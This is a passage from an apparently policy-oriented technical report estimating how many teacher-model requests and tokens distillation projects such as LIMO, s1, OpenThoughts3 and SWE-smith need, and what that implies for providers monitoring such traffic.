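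The 817 problems came from a pool of tens of millions. Ye and colleagues first removed the problems that a small Qwen math model could solve in a few attempts. They then had R1, DeepSeek's 32B student and other reasoning models attempt the rest repeatedly, and kept those on which even these models often failed. Not all of the solutions are teacher output, because some came from official answer keys and human experts, and others from several models including R1. The researchers read through the solutions to work out what a good reasoning chain looks like.

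Ye and colleagues don't report how many problems they gave R1 or how many times it attempted each. If R1 attempted 100,000 problems four times each at 10,000 tokens per attempt, it wrote 4 billion tokens, about half of the best guess for DeepSeek's whole dataset. A project that keeps only a small set of examples can therefore have traffic that looks like a large project's.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests that most of this search was unnecessary. The researchers had R1 solve 500 problems from past AIME competitions and trained the same Qwen model on the solutions. The model scored 51.5 on AIME 2024, less than 6 points below LIMO, though past AIME problems are ideal preparation for that test. If the researchers used R1's first answer to each problem, they needed only 500 requests. Training on 500 of the easiest problems from MATH, the competition set from which MATH-500 is drawn,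 gave a score about 16 points lower, still roughly double the model's score before training.

The Wu paper presents a data-efficient distillation framework in which a team picks a teacher by trial, keeps only hard questions, and collects several dissimilar traces for each. In its headline result, a math student trained on 965 traces from 237 questions scored 81.9 on AIME 2024 and 77.3 on AIME 2025, ahead of both R1 and QwQ. But this student started as DeepSeek's 32B student, which had already been trained on 800,000 teacher examples, so the total teacher volume behind its scores includes DeepSeek's billions of tokens.

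The new traces alone took more than 965 requests. The framework samples every question several times before filtering, and an average of four kept traces per question implies that some questions were sampled at least five times. Sampling each of the thousand questions five times would take 5,000 requests and about 62 million tokens, not counting the teacher trials.

### Elicitation or a new skill

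Ye and colleagues attribute these results to elicitation. They argue that the base model already has the mathematical knowledge, and that a few good examples show it how to use that knowledge in extended reasoning. If they are right, the amount of teacher output a project needs depends less on how hard the target skill is than on how much of it the base model already has.

The wrong answers in s1's training set are a strong argument for elicitation. Nearly half of the thousand solutions were incorrect, yet the student's AIME 2024 score almost doubled. It can hardly have learned new mathematics from such a set, but even a wrong solution could teach it to write out steps, check them and start again. The Wu results for phi-4 fit this account. The model used about 1,500 tokens on an AIME 2024 question before training on R1's traces and about 12,300 afterward.

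Training without teacher text can also bring out much of the same skill. Without budget forcing, s1 scores within 3 points of the 32B model that DeepSeek trained with RL alone on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond. *It's Not That Simple* cites several follow-up studies in which simple RL also worked on smaller models. RL over millions of attempts may build skill as well as bring it out, so the similar scores don't prove that both methods brought out the same skill.

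To test how much the base model matters, Ye and colleagues trained an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples. It has the same size and architecture as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct but saw less and poorer mathematical text in pre-training. After training on the examples, it scored 10.0 on AIME 2024 and 60.4 on MATH-500, compared with 57.1 and 94.8 for the newer model. This is the clearest evidence that a thousand examples can't make up for a weak base model. The comparison's main weakness is that it omits the older model's scores before this training, so readers can't compare how much each model improved.

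Memorized answers may also explain the gap between the two Qwen models. The AIME 2024 questions were public months before Qwen2.5 came out, and its pre-training data may have contained them. Fine-tuning might then mostly help the model recall answers it had already seen. Like DeepSeek, Muennighoff and colleagues could remove overlapping text only from their own training examples.

AIME 2025 took place in February 2025, after the release of Qwen2.5, so its questions provide a better test. GAIR-NLP's *LIMO* (2025), the project's code repository, reports a score of 44.6 on them. In the Wu experiments, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct rose from 10.0 to 46.9 with R1's traces and to 61.0 with QwQ's. The model can't have gained that much by recalling leaked answers, unless many of the questions closely resemble older ones. Most models score lower on the 2025 questions than on the 2024 ones, and s1 drops the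 most, from 50.0 to 26.7. Some of the decline is probably due to a harder exam, since R1 itself drops from 79.8 to 70.0.

Other results also count against the view that the examples change only the format of the answers:

- Muennighoff and colleagues sampled 64 answers per question from the untrained Qwen model and took the most common one. This didn't catch up with s1, so the student is doing more than picking out an answer the original model would usually give anyway.
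- LIMO's training set contains no problems in Chinese, but its student rose from 27.3 to 75.4 on problems from a 2024 Chinese high-school competition.
- Wu and colleagues trained DeepSeek's 32B student on math traces alone and improved its score on hard programming problems from 10.4 to 18.5.

On the same thousand questions, students trained on QwQ's traces scored 14 points higher on AIME 2025 than students trained on R1's. This is harder to fit into the simplest version of the elicitation account, because if the examples only switched on a skill that was already complete, it shouldn't matter much who wrote them. A better reading is that the base model supplies the facts and the individual steps, and the student learns from the teacher's text how to combine them over thousands of tokens. That combination could reasonably be called a new skill, but the label matters little for estimating teacher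 volume, because either way a few hundred to a thousand examples are enough only when the base model already has those facts and steps.

### What a thousand examples can transfer

On this evidence, a state that starts from a strong general model of 14 to 32 billion parameters can count on about a thousand complete traces from a good teacher to transfer extended reasoning on math problems with short, checkable answers. Scores on AIME 2025 rose from between 10 and 17 percent to between 33 and 61 percent, depending on the student and the teacher. Gains of 8 to 15 points on GPQA Diamond suggest that extended reasoning also helps with science questions when the student already knows the relevant facts. A thousand examples can't be relied on to produce similar gains in an older base model or to teach a model facts it lacks, and none of these experiments tested long tasks with tools.

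The teacher volume behind such a result varies much more than the size of the kept set.

| Project | Kept examples | Requests to the teacher | Teacher tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMO's test with past AIME problems | 500 | about 500 | about 5 million, at 10,000 each |
| s1.1 | 1,000 | about 1,000 | about 10 million |
| Wu and colleagues, QwQ traces for plain Qwen | 1,000 | about 1,000 | 12 million |
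| s1 | 1,000 | about 59,000 | 212 million |
| LIMO | 817 | unknown, possibly hundreds of thousands | unknown, possibly billions |

The low figures all depend on someone having already found good questions. Good questions are now easy to get because the s1 (Muennighoff et al.) and LIMO (Ye et al.) datasets are public, including their reasoning traces. A state that wants only this level of mathematical reasoning can download and train on them without sending any requests to a provider.

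## What a million examples add in OpenThoughts3 and Olmo 3

A thousand traces can bring out extended reasoning in a strong 32-billion-parameter model, but open projects have gone on to collect a million examples or more. OpenThoughts3 provides the best evidence of what the extra data adds, because its developers trained the same student model on sets of several sizes made with the same recipe.

### The OpenThoughts3 pipeline

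Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, describe more than 1,000 controlled experiments on how to build a reasoning dataset. A conference version, *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* (2026), followed. In a typical experiment, they varied one step of the pipeline, made 31,600 examples, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them and compared average scores on eight math, code and science benchmarks. They kept the best option, or a nearly equal one that was easier to scale, and moved on to the next step:

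1. Find questions. The researchers compared 62 sources, some written by people and others by language models. Average scores differed by 17 points between the best and worst code sources.
2. Mix sources. One or two good sources per subject worked better than many. Drawing code questions from 16 sources instead of 2 cost 5 points.
3. Filter questions. For code, GPT-4o-mini rated the difficulty of each question, and the researchers kept the hardest. For math and science, GPT-4.1-mini answered each question, and they kept those with the longest answers.
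4. Remove duplicates (for math and science only) and collect 16 answers to each question.
5. Filter answers. No filter clearly helped, so the final pipeline skips this step.
6. Choose a teacher. R1 wrote the answers in the earlier experiments, but QwQ-32B replaced it for the final set.

The final run started from about 4 million candidate questions, 2.9 million of them in math. Filtering left about 300,000, and removing duplicates left about 190,000. The researchers then drew 75,000 of these at random.

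| Subject | Distinct questions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Math | 53,000 | 850,000 |
| Code | 16,000 | 250,000 |
| Science | 6,000 | 100,000 |
| All | 75,000 | 1.2 million |

A sample of 12,000 complete traces averaged 11,593 tokens each, which puts the whole set at about 14 billion tokens, more than three times the size of the set DeepSeek kept. Guha and colleagues trained for five passes over the data. For a 7B student, that takes roughly 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, under a third of the monitored threshold in MIRI's draft treaty. A 32B student trained the same way would need about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which is above the threshold.

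### Points gained per tenfold increase in data

The table gives the 7B student's scores before training and at three sizes of the full mix. The last two columns show the gain per tenfold increase in examples, calculated by dividing each gain by the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the two set sizes. The LiveCodeBench scores aren't comparable with DeepSeek's because the problems here date from May 2023 to May 2024.

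| Benchmark | Before | 12,000 | 100,000 | 1.2 million | Points per tenfold, 12,000 to 100,000 | Points per tenfold, 100,000 to 1.2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.0 | 34.0 | 54.3 | 69.0 | 22.0 | 13.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.0 | not given | 41.0 | 53.3 | – | 11.4 |
| MATH-500 | 70.8 | 84.0 | 89.0 | 90.0 | 5.4 | 0.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 24.6 | 45.6 | 51.0 | 53.7 | 5.9 | 2.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 36.2 | 40.7 | 43.7 | 64.5 | 3.3 | 19.3 |

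Averaged over the four benchmarks scored at every dataset size, the student's gain in both intervals was about 9 points for each tenfold increase in examples. The first 12,000 examples, one percent of the set, account for 14 of the 33 points gained.

The average rose steadily, but the individual benchmarks followed very different curves. MATH-500 was nearly flat after 100,000 examples and GPQA Diamond was flattening, while both AIME scores were still climbing. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, the student scored slightly lower after training than before (10.2 against 12.7). Code gained 7.5 points from the first 100,000 examples and 20.8 from the rest. The low score at 100,000 probably isn't an accident of one training run, because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached only 44.4 after training on a set of the same size.

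Recipe can matter as much as size. The project's first set, with 114,000 examples, took the same 7B model to 25.3 on AIME 2025, and its second, with a million, to 38.7. With the third recipe, 100,000 examples were enough for 41.0. (On AIME 2024 the million-example set stayed ahead, by 60.7 to 54.3.)

Comparisons with other projects' models need more care. Guha and colleagues report that their best student beat DeepSeek's 7B student by 12.4 points on average, but they measured DeepSeek's model at 33.2 on GPQA Diamond, while DeepSeek reports 49.1.

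Part of the measured gain from more data may come from longer training. Under the published settings, a 12,000-example run makes about 470 updates to the student's parameters, while the full run makes about 11,700 before accounting for packing several examples into one sequence.

Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two effects in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They trained the base version of Olmo3-7B on samples of Olmo 3's own reasoning data and held the number of updates at 51,200. The model averaged 17 percent on the two AIMEs and GPQA after one pass over 51,200 examples, and 39 percent after 32 passes over 1,600 examples. Training for 128 passes over 400 examples worked about as well. The model finished its answer in only 24 percent of attempts after the single pass, compared with 89 percent after 32 passes, so repetition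 in large part taught it to finish a long trace.

More distinct examples still helped. In a second experiment, with math traces from Qwen3-8B and 25,600 updates, training on 1,600 examples beat training on 800 by 5 points. Kopiczko and colleagues updated the model after each example, so their best number of passes may not be the best for the larger batches used for OpenThoughts3. Still, a team that can't get more teacher output can make up some of the difference by training on the same examples for more passes, and scores from small sets trained for a few passes probably understate what is possible with those sets.

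### Why s1's curve was flat

Muennighoff and colleagues found no substantial gain from training s1 on all 59,000 examples instead of the selected thousand. OpenThoughts3 used a different student, added different kinds of examples, and tested something different, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

The student model matters most. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on a thousand QwQ traces, so it can be compared directly with the 7B model from the same family that learned from the same teacher.

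| Student | QwQ examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.2 million | 69.0 | 53.3 | 90.0 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1,000 | 67.5 | 61.0 | 92.8 | 63.6 |

Different teams ran these tests, so differences of a few points mean little. But a student more than four times as large matched or beat the smaller one with about a thousandth of the examples. So for math and science questions, a state that can train and run a 32B model has little reason to collect a million traces. It has much more reason to do so if it needs a small model, perhaps because it has few chips to run it on.

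Question selection explains some of the remaining difference. The full s1 pool mixed easy questions in with hard ones, whereas the larger OpenThoughts3 sets contain more questions of the same quality.

The benchmarks differ too. Muennighoff and colleagues tested s1 on math and science, and OpenThoughts3's MATH-500 score also barely changes as examples are added. OpenThoughts3 gained most from the last million examples on a coding test, which s1 didn't include.

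A student that has already learned from a large set gains little from a small one. *Hint Tuning* (2026) reports further training of DeepSeek's 7B student, which had already seen 800,000 teacher examples. Its AIME 2024 scores plateaued, at 50.0, 50.0 and 46.7 with 200, 500 and 800 additional examples from the s1 set.

### Distinct questions and requests

OpenThoughts3 has 1.2 million examples but only 75,000 questions, because the teacher answered each question 16 times. The researchers tested this choice at a fixed size of 31,600 examples. For science, with duplicates removed, 16 answers to each of about 2,000 questions averaged 49.7 on the science benchmarks, compared with 47.5 for one answer to each of 31,600 questions. Results for code were also about equal. In math, 4 answers per question did best and 16 came second.

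Reusing questions helps a developer who has too few good ones, but it doesn't reduce the teacher output needed. The project still took 1.2 million requests for the final answers. A provider that counted only distinct prompts would underestimate the number of requests by a factor of 16.

The results on answer filtering do reduce the amount of teacher output needed. For math, Guha and colleagues generated 63,200 answers, applied each filter and trained on 31,600 of the answers that passed. Training on a random half gave an average math score of 64.8, while training on answers that a GPT model had judged correct gave 61.4. Training on all 63,200 gave 65.6, which is within noise of the random half's score. If a developer can keep every answer, the yield is close to 1 and the number of requests roughly equals the number of examples. At DeepSeek's probable yield of about one half, 1.2 million examples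 would have taken about 2.4 million requests.

Kopiczko and colleagues found a similar result when they trained students on wrong answers. After 16 passes, students trained only on traces with incorrect final answers scored 40.0 on AIME 2024 and 29.3 on GPQA, compared with 37.3 and 23.4 for students trained only on correct ones. They suggest that the wrong answers come from harder problems, where even a failed attempt contains useful reasoning.

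This may not hold for larger students. In the first OpenThoughts set, checking answers lowered the 7B student's average by 3.1 points but raised the 32B student's by 2.4. Checking can also discard much of the teacher's output. When Guha and colleagues had Claude 3.7 answer 10,000 coding problems, 5,800 answers passed.

Shortening the traces is a poor way to save tokens because it lowers the student's scores. In the 12,000-example experiment, removing passages in which the teacher rechecked its work cut the average trace to 328 tokens and the student's average score from 51.4 to 26.3. Dropping every trace above 8,192 tokens lowered the score to 42.3, though it also left fewer examples to train on. For this kind of skill, it is therefore hard to go below the estimate of about 10,000 tokens per response.

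The project's other requests outnumber those for the final set:

| Purpose | Model | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in the final set | QwQ-32B | 1.2 million |
| Filtering the candidate questions | GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini | up to about 4 million |
| Comparing the 62 question sources | R1 | up to about 2 million |

The second figure assumes that the filters ran on the whole pool, and the third assumes that R1 wrote a new answer for each of the 31,600 examples per source. Later steps of the search needed still more answers. Anyone who follows the published recipe can skip the search, and downloading the published dataset also avoids having to generate the data.

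QwQ's weights are public too. Generating 14 billion tokens with a 32B model takes about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which a small cluster can handle. A developer who ran QwQ this way would send a closed provider only the filtering requests, perhaps 4 million of them, to small, cheap models whose output doesn't go into the training set.

### Why a weaker model was the better teacher

QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1, even though R1 is the stronger model. R1 beats QwQ by 8 points on GPQA Diamond, 9 on CodeElo (competitive programming) and 23 on JEEBench (questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam). Yet with the same math questions, students taught by QwQ averaged 71.6 on the math benchmarks, while those taught by R1 averaged 64.8. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus came third as a math teacher, at 49.0. For code, QwQ's lead over R1 was smaller, 29.5 to 27.2.

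Guha and colleagues establish the effect but don't isolate its cause. One explanation, from Hint Tuning, is that a stronger model's reasoning may differ from the student's in notation, abstraction and step size, so the student has to learn a new style and a new skill at once. In that study, traces the student wrote itself gave better results than R1's. Wu and colleagues' idea that QwQ's text is more predictable fits this explanation.

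QwQ may also be the better teacher because it resembles the student, since both come from Alibaba's Qwen team. That can't be the only reason, because Microsoft's phi-4 also scored higher on AIME when trained on QwQ's traces than on R1's in the Wu experiments.

Claude 3.7, a closed model, was no better as a teacher than R1. On the s1 questions, Guha and colleagues report an AIME 2024 score of 40.0 with Claude 3.7's traces and 56.7 with R1's, and a 12-point gap on GPQA. The two models gave about equal results as the code teacher in a larger mix.

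A teacher can still be too weak for more data to help. Kopiczko and colleagues compared two Qwen3 teachers, with 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters. With the smaller teacher, the student's best average was 21.6, and quadrupling the number of updates, which also allowed larger training sets, didn't improve it. With the larger teacher, the same change raised the best average from 26.1 to 35.5. That teacher was good enough for a 7B student to benefit from more data, though it was well below the frontier.

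For math and code reasoning at this level, open-weight teachers did about as well as the closed models tested, or better, so a monitor has less reason to assume that a state must query a closed model. But the experiments used only small students and models no newer than mid-2025, so they don't show which teacher would be best for a student already close to the frontier.

### Olmo 3 and the million-prompt norm

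Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, says SFT sets have on the order of a million prompts with high-quality answers, and thinks the prompts are often harder to get than the answers. With one answer per prompt, that means about a million kept examples, the same scale as DeepSeek's set and OpenThoughts3. With 16 answers per prompt, it would mean 16 million requests. Lambert probably means one answer per prompt, since OpenThoughts3 has far fewer than a million distinct questions.

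The training set for Olmo 3, a family of fully open models from Lambert's institute, is somewhat larger than OpenThoughts3. Kopiczko and colleagues cite Olmo 3 as a pipeline with millions of SFT examples, covering math, code, instruction following and general conversation. Lambert has said its reasoning set contains about 20 billion tokens. That is plausible as an order of magnitude, since 2 million examples of 10,000 tokens each would total 20 billion. Not all of it was new teacher output, because Olmo 3 reuses OpenThoughts data.

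The SFT set also doesn't include the teacher text that the model saw earlier in training. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes midtraining, a stage between pre-training and post-training that used about 100 billion tokens of selected text. This text included reasoning traces that GPT-4.1 and o4-mini wrote for tasks such as debugging a program or working backward from an answer to its problem. It also included 850 million tokens of existing math solutions that GPT-4.1 had edited for clarity.

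This text improved the base model before any SFT. In trial runs of 100 billion tokens each, adding reasoning traces and instruction data raised the average math score from 43.1 to 48.7 and the code score from 23.3 to 24.4. Each score comes from a single run, and the instruction data may have contributed part of the gain.

So Kopiczko and colleagues got strong results from 400 examples with a base model already trained on a large amount of teacher output. Lambert argues that treating midtraining and SFT as separate isn't helpful, and he is right when it comes to counting teacher volume. An estimate based on the SFT set alone is a lower bound on the teacher text behind an Olmo 3 model, and perhaps behind other recent base models whose developers publish less about their data.

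Lambert also cautions that training on a million examples does not produce a finished model. He describes SFT as the start of a long process of generating more data, filtering it and running RL, and says its share of the final performance has fallen as developers have scaled up RL. A competitive post-training effort usually needs a million prompts just to start.

### What the distillation scaling law predicts

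*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge et al., 2025) fits a formula that predicts the student's cross-entropy, L_S, which is its average next-token loss on text. The inputs are the number of parameters in the student, N_S, the number of tokens it is distilled on, D_S, and the teacher's own cross-entropy, L_T. In ordinary training, loss falls as a power law in parameters and tokens, and the distillation law also accounts for the teacher's quality.

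Its main result is that, given enough data or compute, ordinary training reaches a loss at least as low as distillation does. Distillation is more efficient only if the student's tokens or compute stay below a threshold that depends on the student's size, and if the teacher already exists or has other uses. A state that queries someone else's model meets the second condition because the teacher already exists.

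The law doesn't directly apply to the projects described here because it assumes that the student can match the teacher's probabilities, which closed APIs don't expose. Token counts taken from the law would therefore probably be too low. In *Ministral 3* (2026), for example, plain SFT on reasoning traces left Mistral's 3B model verbose and prone to endless repetition, and the company reduced the problem by training on the probabilities of a larger Mistral model.

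The second problem is that cross-entropy can predict reasoning scores poorly. As Kopiczko and colleagues repeated their small training sets, the loss on held-out examples rose while scores on AIME and GPQA improved. Someone relying on a formula that predicted the loss perfectly would have expected the scores to fall.

More recent work on narrow tasks suggests that no single curve describes how the amount of training data affects a student. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) trained students half the size of their teacher and found that the effect depends on the form of the supervision and on how much of the student the training can change. In one setup that included reasoning text, the student's probability estimates first improved and then got worse as the training set grew.

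*Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) found much steadier returns in a chemistry experiment. Increasing the training set from 50,000 to 360,000 examples raised the score on the target task from 19.3 to 32.5, or about 15 points per tenfold increase, with no sign of leveling off. The researchers got the 360,000 examples by removing wrong answers and incomplete traces from a pool of roughly 3 million. If the teacher attempted every question once, they kept only 12 percent of its responses, and the set took about 3 million requests.

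## Coding skill, from contest problems to software agents

The last million examples raised OpenThoughts3's score on the coding test more than on any other benchmark used. But "coding" covers two skills that need very different teacher output. A contest problem takes one request and one long answer, while an agent that repairs a bug in a real codebase sends dozens of requests as it reads files, edits them and runs tests.

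### Contest problems and wrong answers

*OpenCodeReasoning* (Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset built at Nvidia that was the largest of its kind at the time. The team collected 28,904 distinct programming problems from ten contest and practice sites and had R1 answer each about 25 times in Python. The finished set has 736,712 answers with their reasoning traces. The team trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on it for three passes.

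The next table compares their students with students from other distillation projects. Each score is the percentage of 279 LiveCodeBench problems from August 2024 to February 2025 that the student solved.

| Training set | Examples | 7B student | 32B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 14.7 | 30.1 |
| OlympicCoder | 100,000, in C++ | 40.9 | 57.4 |
| First OpenThoughts set | 114,000 | 25.5 | 54.1 |
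| DeepSeek's set | 800,000, of which 211,000 code | 38.0 | 58.1 |
| Ahmad and colleagues | 737,000 | 51.3 | 61.7 |
| R1, the teacher | – | 65.6 | 65.6 |

The 32B student comes within 4 points of its teacher. Most of the gap is on hard problems, where R1 solves 37.4 percent and the student 30.4. The projects differ in subject mix and programming language as well as size, and the other students' scores come from single runs, so the table is only a rough guide to the value of more data. Still, it suggests that more data helps small students most, since going from OlympicCoder's 100,000 examples to 737,000 added about 10 points at 7B and only 4 at 32B.

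A cleaner comparison comes from training one student, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on subsets of the same data. CodeContests is both a source of training problems and a second benchmark.

| Training data | Examples | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to CodeContests problems | 151,251 | 47.0 | 15.3 |
| The same number of wrong answers | 151,251 | 52.3 | 15.5 |
| All answers to CodeContests problems | 445,618 | 54.1 | 16.6 |
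| Full set, with about 16,000 more problems | 736,712 | 59.4 | 23.6 |

Removing incorrect solutions from the training data lowered the student's LiveCodeBench score by 7 points. Only 34 percent of the solutions passed the tests, so a developer who kept only correct ones would have needed about three requests per example and ended up with a worse student. Ahmad and colleagues found that the incorrect solutions came from harder problems, which Kopiczko and colleagues suggest as the explanation for their own similar result. The experiment doesn't show that an incorrect solution teaches more than a correct solution to the same problem.

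New problems helped more than new answers to old ones. The last expansion added 65 percent more examples and raised the two scores by 5.3 and 7.0 points. The researchers saw no plateau at 736,712 examples and attribute the largest gains to adding varied, difficult problems, which are scarce.

Teaching a student a second programming language takes additional teacher output. Adding 355,792 answers in C++ raised the 32B student's score on problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics, which require C++, from 145.5 to 175.5. Its LiveCodeBench score barely changed, going from 61.7 to 61.5.

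The researchers kept wrong answers, so they probably didn't make many more requests than there are examples, about 740,000 for Python alone and 1.1 million with C++ included. They capped R1's output at 16,000 tokens, so the Python set contains at most about 12 billion tokens. If R1's answers were as long as the code examples in DeepSeek's own set, the Python total would be 5.5 billion.

### SWE-smith and its 17,906 attempts

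A software agent is a language model inside a program that carries out its commands. The model reads a bug description, opens files, edits code, runs the tests, and continues until it submits a fix. The usual test of this skill has been SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from 12 Python projects. A fix counts if it passes the project's tests.

In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) trained a student model for such work on trajectories from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They created about 50,000 tasks by inserting bugs into 128 real codebases and had Claude attempt some of them, with a limit of 75 steps and $2 per attempt.

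| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Tasks attempted | 8,686 |
| Attempts | 17,906 |
| Successful trajectories | 6,457 |
| Trajectories kept | 5,016 |

Claude succeeded in 36 percent of its attempts. The researchers then kept at most three trajectories per task, because tasks that Claude solved repeatedly made the student worse. That left 28 percent of the attempts.

The student, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, rose from 6.8 to 40.2 percent on SWE-bench Verified, while Claude scored 58.2 percent with the same agent program. The student had learned much about what a good repair looks like but was far less reliable at getting unstuck. When it ended a run by itself, its fix was right 60 percent of the time, close to Claude's 63. But more than half of its failures came from runs that hit a cost or step limit, often after it had repeated the same kind of command many times. Over a quarter of its runs contained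 at least ten such repetitions in a row, compared with under 4 percent of Claude's.

Much of the gain came early. A version trained on 500 trajectories from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored 28.2, a gain of about 21 points. The next 4,500 added about 12 more, though the change of teacher may account for some of that.

Harder tasks required more attempts from the teacher but did not clearly produce better students. Claude solved 58.6 percent of tasks rated easy and 17.0 percent of those rated hard, so a successful trajectory on a hard task took more than three times as many attempts. The 7B students trained on 500 trajectories at four levels of difficulty scored between 10.8 and 13.6, with no clear trend. But in math, s1 and OpenThoughts3 both got better students by choosing harder questions.

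### From trajectories to exchanges and tokens

On the SWE-bench tasks it solved, Claude averaged 29.1 steps, or about 29 exchanges with the provider. At that rate, the 17,906 attempts would have taken about 520,000 exchanges, or roughly 100 for every trajectory kept. Failed attempts may have run longer, but the 75-step limit keeps the total below 1.35 million.

The model keeps no memory between exchanges, so the agent program sends the whole history again at every step. Suppose the opening prompt has P tokens, and each step adds a tokens written by the model and o tokens returned by the tools. Over E exchanges:

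input tokens = E × P + (a + o) × E(E − 1) / 2

output tokens = E × a

Output grows in proportion to the number of steps, but input grows roughly with the square of that number. Suppose a project wants 5,000 trajectories and keeps one attempt in four. Each attempt has 40 steps, the opening prompt has 2,000 tokens, and each step adds 300 tokens from the model and 500 from the tools. Each attempt then uses 704,000 input tokens and 12,000 output tokens.

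| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 5,000 / 0.25 | 20,000 |
| Exchanges | 20,000 × 40 | 800,000 |
| Output tokens | 20,000 × 12,000 | 240 million |
| Input tokens | 20,000 × 704,000 | 14 billion |

The provider therefore receives almost 60 tokens for each token it returns. The best guess for DeepSeek's 800,000 examples was 1.4 million requests and 8.4 billion output tokens. This agent project would need more than half as many requests but only 3 percent as much output, so a provider that looks for large volumes of output could easily miss it. On the same assumptions, the 13 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to the Chinese company MiniMax would cover about 325,000 attempts.

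The token figures depend heavily on the assumed length of a step. If the model also wrote 1,000 tokens of hidden reasoning at each step, its output would rise to about 1 billion tokens, still far below the input. Providers can reuse their earlier processing of the repeated history, which lowers the cost of the input but not the amount the customer sends.

Published token counts for agent datasets usually leave out this repetition. The agent data in *SoFT* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning methods, contains 53.6 million tokens, of which the model wrote 7.3 million (14 percent). The total excludes the teacher's reasoning, which the researchers removed, and includes each piece of text only once. In the worked example, a trajectory counted this way has 34,000 tokens, about a twentieth of what the agent program sent.

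### How often an attempt is worth keeping

A yield of one in four fits SWE-smith, but other projects kept far more.

| Project | Type of task | Attempts | Kept or successful | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Bug repair | 17,906 | 5,016 | 28% |
| *ZGCM-1* (2026) | Research, software and terminal work | 22,309 | 15,748 | 71% |
| *Fisher-R1* (2026) | Statistical analysis | 4,611 | 3,851 | 84% |

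For *Fisher-R1*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed a fixed five-step workflow and mainly had to reach the right conclusion from a hypothesis test, which is easier than finding a bug in an unfamiliar codebase. The figure for *ZGCM-1*, an open model for math and agentic search, may overstate the yield, because its developers also removed malformed records. Teacher models have also improved since Claude 3.7. At a yield of 0.8, the worked example would take 250,000 exchanges instead of 800,000.

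A developer may not need to check for success at all. One large open project of 2026 filtered trajectories by their length instead.

### OpenThoughts-Agent and the newer tests

In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) extended the OpenThoughts approach to agents. They ran more than 100 experiments on how to choose tasks, teachers and trajectories, then trained Qwen3-32B on 100,000 trajectories from GLM-4.7, a Chinese open-weight model. The student's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 29.1 to 54.0 percent.

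Scores on that benchmark now deserve less weight. OpenAI withdrew it as a measure of coding ability in February 2026, after an audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the problems it examined had tests that rejected correct fixes. The same student's score rose from 7.5 to 26.2 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a newer test with 89 handmade command-line tasks for agents, in areas from software engineering to system administration. Its average over seven agent benchmarks, five of which the researchers had not used during development, rose from 22.8 to 44.8.

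The next table shows scores by data size, with a sample of 100 tasks standing in for the full SWE-bench Verified.

| Trajectories | 8B, SWE-bench sample | 8B, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 32B, SWE-bench sample | 32B, Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 1.5 | – | – |
| 10,000 | 24.3 | 7.9 | – | – |
| 31,600 | 26.3 | 7.9 | 48.0 | 21.2 |
| 100,000 | 39.7 | 10.9 | 55.7 | 26.2 |

Neither student had leveled off at 100,000 trajectories. *SWE-Dev* (2025), an earlier project on software agents, also found that solve rates rose with the number of trajectories. Its larger students gained more, the reverse of the pattern in contest problems. Of the two students above, the 8B gained more from the last tripling of the data on the SWE-bench sample, but the 32B gained more on Terminal-Bench.

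The gains depended on varied tasks. When Raoof and colleagues expanded the set by having the teacher repeat the same tasks, scores stopped improving after 31,600 trajectories. Scores rose again when a language model rewrote 997 of the task descriptions into more than 21,000 variants, even though the underlying problems stayed the same. For math and science reasoning, 16 answers to one question had worked about as well as answers to 16 questions, so an agent project probably needs more distinct prompts than a reasoning project does.

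The strongest model was again not the best teacher. Five students were each trained on 10,000 trajectories from a different teacher, and the weakest student was the one trained on GPT-5.3-Codex, a closed model that scored highest on these benchmarks. That student solved 3.8 percent of Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 8.6 percent for the student of GLM-4.7, possibly because a closed model's trajectories show its actions without the full reasoning behind them. The comparison can't confirm this, since the teachers also differ in style and tool use.

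The length filter kept trajectories with at least five turns. With the total number of training tokens held fixed, students trained on these trajectories scored an average of 3.5 points higher than students trained on a random sample. The trajectories averaged about 14,700 tokens, so the final set has roughly 1.5 billion. If their prompts and steps were as long as those in the worked example, each trajectory took about 16 exchanges, and the whole set took about 1.6 million.

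To find good tasks, Raoof and colleagues compared 95 sources with 10,000 trajectories each, about 950,000 in total and over nine times as many as in the final set. The teacher's weights are public, so no provider had to see any of these trajectories. But the researchers did query closed models to select tasks, using the length of GPT-5's replies as a sign of difficulty. As with OpenThoughts3, the finished dataset is public, so a state could train on it without repeating the search or running the teacher.

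### LIMI and the claim for 78 examples

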